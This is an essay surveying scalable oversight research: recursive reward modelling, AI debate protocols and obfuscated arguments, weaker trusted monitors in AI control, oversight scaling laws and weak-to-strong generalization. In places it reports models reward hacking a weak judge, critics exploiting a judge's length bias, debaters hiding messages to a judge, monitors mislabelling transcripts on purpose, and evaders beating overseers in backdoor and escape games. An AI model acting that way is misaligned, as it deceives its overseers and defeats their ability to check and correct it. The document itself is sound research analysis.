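Experts found that the finished model had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The same model wrote and checked these proofs. For every problem it fully solved, its proof had passed all 64 of its own checks, and on the others it usually identified real faults in its proofs. Because the experts judged the results independently, this is good evidence that the model's verdicts tend to be correct, though it covers at most a few dozen problems. The model also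 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but this is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier marked the proofs, and only DeepSeek's model had been trained to score well with it.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed a more general way to build up levels of checking. People first train a model on a task they can judge unaided. This model then helps them judge another model's work on a harder task, and the second model helps them with a harder task still. For example, a person needs a long time to read and assess a whole fantasy novel. To train a model to write one, people could use helper models that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. They would train the helpers in the same way, since each helper's job is easier to judge than a novel.

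The method works only if each helper's task is simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge. Saunders and colleagues warn that this isn't always possible. A plan for dealing with climate change may raise complex economic questions, and answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change. Leike discussed a similar difficulty with code. Proving that a bug exists might take a test so complicated that people need another model to find mistakes in the test.

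The helpers must also cover every aspect that matters. If none of them checks whether the novel is original, for instance, the writing model may learn to copy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests having one model propose how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what is missing.

The regress objection leaves open whether errors grow from level to level. Suppose each model's error rate is 2 percent from its own mistakes, plus a fixed multiple of its helper's error rate. If the multiple is 0.5, the error rate goes from 2 to 3 to 3.5 percent over the first three levels and never exceeds 4 percent. If the multiple is 1.5, it goes from 2 to 5 to 9.5 percent and passes 25 percent at the fifth level.

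Leike also pointed out that a model might recognise when a task is too hard for people to check, and exploit this. He proposes keeping some chance that people will evaluate any given piece of work. They would first judge each piece of assistance separately, then use it to judge the whole. He expects the method to work for long enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, but not indefinitely.

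Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging becomes easier at higher levels. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, criticised pairs of answers, criticised pairs of critiques, and so on, choosing a final answer at each level. The table shows how often their final answers to mathematics questions were right. The right-hand column is for harder questions, for which the model Qwen2.5-72B produced all the earlier answers and critiques.

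| Level | Judging people's work | Judging the model's work |
|---|---|---|
| Answering alone | 66.3% | 43.8% |
| Critique | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| Critique of critiques | 90.6% | 70.3% |
| One level higher | 93.8% | 65.6% |

When people judged one another's work, each level took them about 15 minutes. A critique of critiques takes about as much effort as five separate answers, but a vote among five answers was right only 81.8 percent of the time, so the improvement didn't come just from extra effort. The last step is less convincing, since the gain on people's work was two questions out of 64, and accuracy on the model's work fell.

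When models did all the judging, higher levels mostly failed to improve on the models' first answers. On questions that Qwen2.5-14B often got wrong, it recovered the right answer only 1.1 percent of the time when both answers it was criticising were wrong, and 1.3 percent of the time two levels higher. When one of the two answers was right, it gave the right answer just over half the time at every level. For this model, the questions didn't get easier at higher levels, and adding levels only passed errors on to the next one. Newer models may do better, but this result shows why developers need to test whether the questions get easier at each level.

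### When the critic finds nothing

A critic can miss problems, so a clean review doesn't prove that there are none. OpenAI's reviewer made no comment on 64 percent of the changes that Codex wrote alone, but we can't tell from this figure how many of those changes contained bugs. Suppose that 20 percent of changes have a serious bug, and that a reviewer catches 80 percent of these and raises no false alarms. About 4.8 percent of the changes with a clean review would still have a serious bug.

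Even if a critic reported every flaw that people could confirm, the flaws they couldn't confirm would remain. Leike accepts this limit for alignment research and hopes that research with no flaws people could confirm would already be very useful. A second critic that argues against the first might help people judge harder cases.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that programmers may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. Developers need evidence from a source other than the critic, such as bugs found later, to learn what it misses. OpenAI has seen fewer approved changes that needed a later bug fix. This suggests that its reviewer is reducing the number of bugs that get through, although better coding models could also have contributed to the decline.

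## Debate before a weaker judge

A judge usually sees a critic's report without a rebuttal. In debate, two equally strong models dispute each other's statements, and each gains by showing the judge where the other is wrong.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the rules of debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two models, Alice and Bob, each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, and the models learn by playing against copies of themselves. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

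Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. A judge who likes warm weather would choose Bali at this point. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when the losing side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind.

### Sixty claims out of a million

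Suppose Alice's answer rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level then has a million claims, and the answer fails if any of them is false. A judge who spent a minute on each would need almost two years without a break.

In a debate, Bob says one of the ten top claims is false. Alice defends it with the ten claims beneath it, and Bob chooses again. After six choices, they disagree about a single claim at the bottom. The judge has read 60 claims by then but has to rule only on that one.

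If Alice is right, every path ends at a true claim and Bob loses. If she is wrong and Bob knows where, he can lead the judge to the false claim. He can also object that a set of ten claims wouldn't establish the one above it even if all were true. Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting.

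### What perfect play can settle

If the judge is a fast program, mathematicians can work out which questions debate can settle. A judge working alone can answer the questions in P, and a judge who checks one model's answer can settle those in NP. Mathematicians believe that each further turn, as Bob replies and Alice replies to him, widens the range. Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's size, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a program can solve using memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long it takes.

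One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below 2^1000 and how many of them are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After 1,000 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge otherwise only adds and subtracts, while the best known way of counting the primes directly takes roughly 2^500 steps.

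The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes, and that the judge follows a fixed procedure without mistakes. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy for debates before people, not as a forecast of what real models will achieve.

Under these assumptions, debate answers both objections. The judge can't count the primes but can still tell whose count is wrong, which contradicts premise 3 of the redundancy objection. According to premise 4 of the regress objection, a verdict deserves trust only if something has checked its source. Here neither Alice nor Bob needs to have been checked, because each gains by exposing the other's false statements. This protection fails if the debaters share an error or if the judge can't be persuaded to give up a false belief. Irving and colleagues worry that people tend to accept arguments for what they already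 think.

### When one prover is enough

Some researchers drop the opponent and train one model, the prover, to convince a verifier, which they call a prover-verifier game. In some versions the verifier is also a trained model, so one can ask who checked it. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) instead used a short program written by hand. Its designers can prove that it will almost never accept a wrong answer, whatever the question and however capable the prover.

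Researchers tested whether a small model could find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. For example, the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and a model can prove it by showing that 53 divides both numbers and that 212 − 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. A model trained on worked proofs with intermediate steps gave the right answer for 98.6 percent of number pairs and proved it for 96.7 percent. A model trained without the intermediate steps proved its answer for only 60.3 percent.

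Nobody can write a program to decide whether a contract is well drafted. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the most powerful theorems about single provers are false when some steps depend on human judgement that the verifier can consult but not analyse. Competition between two provers can make up for part of this loss, which is a reason to have a second debater.

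### Lies that nobody can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates about physics questions with people as both debaters and judges. They found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, when a debater made a vague statement and later reinterpreted it, the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved at the time of the statement, which didn't know how the debate had gone afterwards. But they found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which contain a false step that neither side can find.

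Their example is a number N that is the product of two secret primes of 1,000 digits each. Fast tests can show that N isn't prime without revealing its factors. Alice still claims that N is prime, because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which. Whichever range he picks, Alice splits it in two, and he faces the same problem again.

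If Bob could always pick the correct half, about 3,300 choices would lead him to a factor, which nobody knows how to find in practice. If he guesses, he will almost certainly end up challenging a true statement that some particular number doesn't divide N. Alice then wins with an answer that both debaters knew was false.

The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because an honest one can look the same. It may also have thousands of steps, all of which have to be right, and a dishonest Bob can claim that it contains a mistake he can't find. In both cases, nearly every step the judge examines will be correct.

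Barnes and Christiano don't think the primes example would defeat debate in practice. An honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They were more worried because people could build obfuscated arguments for all of the physics questions they studied. To build such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. After repeating this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has many false premises, from which almost anything follows.

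They concluded that judges can rely on debate only if random probing would have found a flaw. This requires an argument that is short, or one that stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. In the tree with a million claims, if Bob has to guess, he finds a single false claim once in a million debates. If the answer could fail only when a tenth of the bottom claims were false, he would find a false one in about one debate in ten.

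Leike replied in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that the primality example is harmless because people can understand why the fast tests work and accept their results as evidence. He would reject claims that lack such evidence, like the code that relied on an unproved prime, and he doubted that losing some true claims would matter much for alignment research. Barnes and Christiano expected the loss to be serious, because experts are justified in believing far more than they can prove to a layperson step by step.

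### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, Alice has to write out every step of her argument. To claim that N is prime by listing the numbers that don't divide it, she would have to write about 10^1000 lines. Bob reads the whole argument and names one step as wrong, and the judge examines only that step. The protocol is doubly efficient because the honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself and the judge needs far less. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

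If people always judge the same question the same way, the number of judgements they must make stays fixed however long the argument is. Real judgements vary, so the researchers also prove a version of the result in which Alice states probabilities. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because it has a clear flaw. She has to say what share of people would agree with leaving it out, perhaps three quarters. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a number of people and compares their answers with her figure.

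This version also requires that if the probability of every human judgement shifted by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer would shift by no more than K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². If small shifts at every step of an argument add up, K can be as large as the number of steps, and the protocol then doesn't reduce the number of human judgements.

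The number of opinions the judge needs is fixed, but it can be large. When K is 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million opinions to settle one disputed step, and it guarantees the honest side only a 60 percent chance of winning. Repeating the debate raises that chance, and a tighter proof might reduce the number of opinions, but nobody could run the protocol in this form.

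The larger limitation is that Alice must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, that argument can be far too long to write out, even when the model's own reasoning was short. For instance, a chess master may see at a glance that a position is lost, but a proof for beginners would have to cover thousands of lines of play.

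### Estimating where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to the branching argument but gives Bob an easier job. He estimates how likely each claim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains in proportion to his error.

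Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which it is. Her conclusion needs all ten to be true, so Bob can give each claim a 90 percent chance of being true and still maintain that the conclusion is false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, but Bob's estimate is then off by only 10 percentage points, so she gains little and he no longer loses just because he can't find the flaw.

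The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a minimum reward if she can answer every question her argument raises and the argument is stable. Stability means that if each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, for some fairly small number ρ. A dishonest Alice can expect at most a small reward from wrong answers, even if her argument is unstable. The protocol rejects a true answer if no stable argument for it exists, much as Leike recommended for claims without evidence.

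The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Alice could still win some of them with a false answer. It also assumes that Bob has more computation than Alice by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each step. That term is about a billion for ten claims and about 10^89 for 99, so the method suits only arguments with a few claims per step. The July 2026 version corrects the original theorem, which defined stability incorrectly.

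### Robust and fragile arguments

A simpler protocol removes some of these limits. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice claims that most of the papers on a question support her answer. Suppose there are 99 papers, and she says that 66 of them do. If most papers don't support her, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and expose her at least a quarter of the time, even if he doesn't know which claims are false.

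Now suppose she says only 50 of the 99 papers support her. One false claim would overturn her majority, and Bob's chance of finding it falls to 2 percent. The protocol therefore lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he shows that it is.

If the argument has three levels like the one with 66 papers, Bob exposes a lie in at least one debate in 64. About 190 debates give him a 95 percent chance of exposing one, even though there are 970,000 claims at the bottom level. Li and colleagues proved that this works for every question, not just on average, and that each debater's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does.

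They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only use human judgements, with no information about how people reach them. This confirms the limit that Barnes and Christiano suspected, at least under that assumption. If an argument fails when any of its ten claims is false, Bob has a one in ten chance of guessing the false claim at each level, so for the tree with a million claims, debate is no more efficient than searching at random.

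Mathematical proofs are fragile in this way, since one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Stability is a reasonable requirement for such conclusions, because a verdict that would flip if one study out of 99 turned out to be flawed doesn't deserve much confidence.

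A debater can also pursue an aim of its own while keeping the verdict correct, because opposed incentives keep the debaters honest only about the question that decides who wins. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse this for the 2023 protocol, which tolerates small errors in Alice's probabilities. She can use those errors to pass hidden information to the judge, a little in every round, and still win. Their remedy is to look for errors that persist over many rounds, which makes this harder without ruling it out. In ordinary debates she could do something similar by choosing which true facts to mention.

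### Judges who lack the evidence

When Irving and colleagues wrote their proposal, models couldn't hold a useful debate in words, so they tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that guessed the digit from a few pixels. Given six random pixels, it was right 59.4 percent of the time. In the debates, an honest player and a liar each named a digit in advance and then took turns revealing pixels, six in all. The honest player won 88.9 percent of the time. With four pixels, the judge alone was right 48.2 percent of the time, and the honest player won 85.2 percent of the debates.

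The debaters had an advantage here because they could see the whole image. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment replaces a debater that "thinks better" with one that "knows more". Many later experiments also gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In one common design, the judge has to answer a question about a long passage that only the debaters have read.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that debate did better when the passage under debate was hidden from the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage is smaller when the judge can read the passage too. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak judges on mathematics, code and logic, where nothing had to be hidden, and found smaller gains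 from debate than in the hidden-passage experiments.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which judges did worse with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A consultant free to choose its answer would mislead the judge less often, so this baseline may overstate debate's advantage.

Experiments with hidden passages provide little evidence about the redundancy objection, because a judge that lacks only the passage could answer the question if given it. Debate helps by putting the right quotations in front of the judge, but that doesn't show that the judge can check work it couldn't do itself. Testing that requires a judge that sees everything the debaters see and is still worse at the task.

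### Judges who lack the ability

Elasky and colleagues ran such a test on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a second copy of it acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was right. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer chose its own answer but had no critic.

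The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how much the judge's score changed when debate replaced consultancy. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Task | Debater, solving alone | Judge, solving alone | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
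| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 points |

The small changes for gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B could be due to chance. The gain for Qwen3.5-35B fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. For the three judges that improved, debate lowered the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10 points and left the true acceptance rate roughly the same.

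Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles, but a critic made it much better at judging solutions to them. This is good evidence against the redundancy objection, because nobody had hidden anything from the judge.

All the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, including those whose judges didn't improve. Debate helped only when the critic was also better at checking than the judge was on its own, and the judge tested the critic's points instead of merely summarising them. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had checked the work for itself in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs of models.

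Two further results weaken the experiment's support for debate in particular. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided nearly all of the benefit. Where debate helped, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's own, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict without a judge. The judge is needed if the critic might lie, but these critics had not been rewarded in training for winning.

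Debate is meant to help human judges as well as models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with models, all on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to judge. The people's judgements improved, but the results for models were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models were usually right before any debate, so a high score afterwards wouldn't by itself show that debate had helped.

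### Training debaters to win

The theory is about models trained to win, but most experiments leave out this training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) included it, training a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems with verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. In some runs, the judge saw only the solution. In others, the same model also learned to write critiques, and received a higher reward as a critic when the judge rejected the solution.

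Without a critic, the generator soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The generator's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent when the reward came from an answer key.

The judge, which could solve only 66.7 percent of these problems, helped train a model that surpassed it. But most of the model's improvement also occurred without a critic. The critic mainly kept accuracy from falling afterwards, which matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Some of the delay in that fall may be due to the learning rate, which was four times lower in the debate runs.

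An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the generator rebut the critique made up for this. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful in training than they were for the untrained debaters that Elasky and colleagues studied.

The training also showed a problem with opposed incentives, which reward both sides for convincing the judge whether or not they are right. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, even when the solution was correct, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers impose a restriction of this kind, but a short limit can also prevent an honest critic from explaining a complicated flaw.

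## Checking for bad intent with a weaker, trusted model

AI control starts from a more pessimistic assumption than debate does, that the generator may be working against its developers. The developers try to stop it from doing serious harm even if it is. A weaker, trusted model, called the monitor, watches the generator and flags suspicious actions for a person to investigate.

The redundancy objection to this plan is that a monitor can recognise sabotage only if it understands the work. A monitor that understood the work well enough to judge it could have done the work itself, so nobody would need to run a model they distrust. If the monitor doesn't understand the work, the lack of a flag is no evidence that the work is safe.

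### Competence and trustworthiness

A model can be competent enough to do the work without being likely to use that competence as its users want. The objection treats "good enough" as a single quality and so misses this difference. The generator is more competent, but the developers have better grounds for trusting the monitor. If they had a model that was as competent as the generator and that they could trust as much as the monitor, they should let it do the work, and the objection would be right.

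The monitor is trusted partly because it is weak. A model that can't plan a long deception is unlikely to be carrying one out, however it was trained. This is a reason to think the monitor is honest, but it can still make mistakes.

A model can often notice that something is wrong with a task it couldn't do itself. If a developer asks an agent to change the colours on a web page and it opens a file of passwords, a monitor can flag this without knowing anything about web design. Narrow checkers can also help with ordinary quality. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites many cases in which feedback from small, specialised verifiers improved a strong model.

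A weaker, trusted model has difficulty noticing when a stronger model works slightly worse than usual or hides a flaw in work that looks normal, since finding the flaw can take as much skill as doing the work. The regress objection therefore fails for acts that look out of place, but it still largely applies to harm that only an expert would recognise.

### Fifty bad acts or one

Suppose a monitor has a 5 percent chance of flagging each bad act, independently of the others. Over 50 acts, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. Even a poor monitor is therefore likely to expose a model that has to misbehave many times to achieve anything. However, the first flag comes on average at the 20th act, so the developers need to be able to undo or tolerate the harm from the earlier acts.

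The chance of a flag is 40 percent if the damage takes ten acts, but it is still 5 percent if a single act does irreversible harm. In that case, the flag helps only if it comes before the act takes effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from the company's own models, makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats.

When a single failure could make developers lose control permanently, their total risk grows with each repetition. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give the chance of still being in control after n occasions as (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of permanently losing control on each occasion. If every new generation of models carries a 10 percent risk, the chance of still being in control after seven generations is 48 percent.

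The 92 percent figure assumes that the monitor has an independent 5 percent chance of flagging each bad act. Suppose the monitor always recognises 5 percent of the kinds of bad act and never recognises the rest. Its average detection rate is still 5 percent, but if a model picks one kind at random and repeats it 50 times, the chance of a flag is only 5 percent. Measuring only the average detection rate can't distinguish this monitor from one with an independent chance of flagging each act.

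Real monitors probably fall somewhere in between. A monitor that misjudges one act is likely to misjudge similar ones, and a generator working against its users would tend to repeat whatever had gone unnoticed. But a lack of independence can also help the monitor. If it reads the whole history, several mildly odd acts may look much worse together than any one of them does alone.

### The cost of false alarms

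A monitor that flagged 5 percent of acts at random would also have a 92 percent chance of flagging at least one act out of 50. It would be just as likely to flag a model that had done nothing wrong. The detection rate is therefore useful only if the monitor flags innocent acts much less often than harmful ones.

Suppose one act in 10,000 is bad, and the monitor flags 5 percent of bad acts and 0.1 percent of innocent ones. In a million acts, it flags 5 of the 100 bad ones and about 1,000 innocent ones, so about one flag in 200 is justified. If each flag takes ten minutes to investigate, investigating them all takes people nearly 170 hours, and 95 bad acts still get through.

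Serious misbehaviour can be far rarer than this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. If Claude had wrongly escalated one in every 1,000 flagged transcripts, people would have had to read about 9,200.

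These incidents also show how hard it can be to infer intent from an act. All four happened during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to run in a simulation without internet access. Claude had been told this, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The same actions would have harmed nobody in the simulation.

A monitor's detection rate applies only to the work it is given to check. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four incidents, because it did not cover the set of transcripts that contained the fourth.

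### When the generator pulls ahead

A monitor can easily recognise that changing the colours on a web page doesn't require a file of passwords. But if the task is to reorganise all of a company's software, the generator may have good reasons for opening thousands of sensitive files, and the monitor may be unable to assess those reasons. It then has to flag a lot of innocent work or let through actions it can't assess. The redundancy objection returns here, because as the difference in ability grows, the monitor needs more of the generator's competence to tell good reasons from bad ones.

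Engels and colleagues estimated how the success of oversight changes with this difference. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to defeat an evader, and scored each model separately in each role. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. A 400-point lead on this scale means people are expected to prefer the stronger model's answer about 91 percent of the time. The table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the evader has a 400-point lead.

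| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who gains more from general ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful change to a program | Evader | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

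Debate looks much safer than the other games, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Across the games, the chance of successful oversight generally fell as the evader's lead grew.

The result for code is less worrying than it looks. Stronger evaders did better because more of their harmful changes worked, but their working changes were no more likely to escape notice than those from weaker models. Many would also have been obvious to a person.

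The percentages don't predict results in real monitoring, because the games were simple and the researchers had instructed the evaders to misbehave. A model whose training had given it harmful aims might behave differently.

Developers could also build up to a much stronger model in steps, with each model overseeing the training of the next, as in the daisy chain of verifiers. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps, which depends on whether overseers have an advantage over evaders of equal ability.

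Suppose that an overseer beats an equally able evader 91 percent of the time, that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and that the final model is 800 points stronger than the first overseer. By their formula, overseeing the final model directly succeeds 9 percent of the time. If the gap is split into four steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76 percent of the time, and all four succeed 33 percent of the time. A fifth step would slightly lower the overall success rate, because the added chance of failure outweighs the benefit of smaller steps. If overseers have no advantage over equally able evaders, a single step is best, and it succeeds 1 percent of the time.

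This calculation assumes the steps are independent, but Engels and colleagues warn that in practice an error at one step might make later errors more or less likely.

### A stronger monitor

In three of the four games, greater capability improved models' oversight more than their ability to evade it. This favors using a stronger monitor. But the developers trusted the old monitor partly because it was weak, so they need another reason to trust its replacement.

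Such reasons are hard to find. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that we have no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

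A capable model can also do a monitor's job dishonestly. In 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described experimental scenarios in which leading models that could label transcripts correctly mislabelled them to influence what happened later.

Developers might instead use the weak, trusted model to train a stronger monitor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a student can surpass a weaker teacher in this way. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on these imperfect labels. They then calculated the share of the gap between the two models that the student had recovered:

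(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

For example, the share is one half if the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the student reaches 75 percent, and the strong model could reach 90 percent with correct labels.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when trained by a teacher at about the level of GPT-2. Rewarding GPT-4 for confident answers, even when they contradicted the teacher, raised this to nearly 80 percent. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing. When the task was to predict which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered around 10 percent. That task is closer to a monitor's job because it requires judging another model's output.

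Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model already knows much of what it needs from its original training, so the teacher only has to show it which knowledge to use. This is further evidence that a useful supervisor doesn't need the abilities of the model it supervises. But the students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. When a student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had finished its first pass through the training data.

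The researchers list two reasons why the problem may be harder with superhuman models. First, those models may imitate human mistakes more easily than these students imitated a small model's. Second, GPT-4's training data included a great deal of human work at the level the researchers were trying to draw out, whereas there may be no such examples of superhuman knowledge.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical support for part of this account. It attributes the main limits to the teacher's quality and to training the student too closely on the teacher's labels. Methods have improved since 2023, at least in experiments like the one Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran with research agents.

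A high score shows that the student is accurate on questions the researchers have answers to. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) raises the concern that a student might behave well in areas its teacher's knowledge covers and badly elsewhere. The teacher couldn't detect the bad behavior, so someone would need another source of ground truth before relying on the student as a monitor.

### What keeps the risk low now

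METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training.

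They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so it didn't test the monitors directly.

A monitor that misses most of a model's bad acts may be good enough if the model can't do catastrophic harm, but it may not be good enough for a more capable model. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR had already agreed with Anthropic partly because the models' capabilities were limited. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, and suspected that the model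 had misbehaved in similar ways undetected.

It is unclear how much longer limited capability will keep the risk low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automating research. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic itself lists as limitations that its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

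## Where a chain of checkers can end

Anthropic's risk report was itself a check, METR's review checked that report, and a sceptic could then ask who has checked METR. According to the regress objection, such questions never reach a satisfactory end. The objection relies on premise 4, that a verdict deserves trust only if something has checked its source, and premise 5, that every source and every checker is a model.

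### Going on forever, in a circle, or stopping

Ancient Greek sceptics argued that someone who has to justify a claim can only go on giving reasons forever, argue in a circle, or stop at something they accept without a reason. The sceptics thought none of these would justify the claim. A chain of models that check one another has the same three options.

Nobody can run an endless chain of checks, but developers don't need one unless they want certainty. A few checks can make undetected errors unlikely if the checkers make different mistakes.

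A chain of checkers can form a circle, for example when two models grade each other's work. This can expose errors, because if their verdicts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. But if both models make the same mistake, each will approve the other's work.

The remaining option is to end the chain. Yin argues that it can end at a program that is guaranteed to settle the question, a definition, or an agreed standard, but never at another model. For example, a laboratory can check its ruler against a more accurate one, and that ruler against a better one still. The chain ends at the definition of the metre as the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second, which needs no further check because it sets what a metre is.

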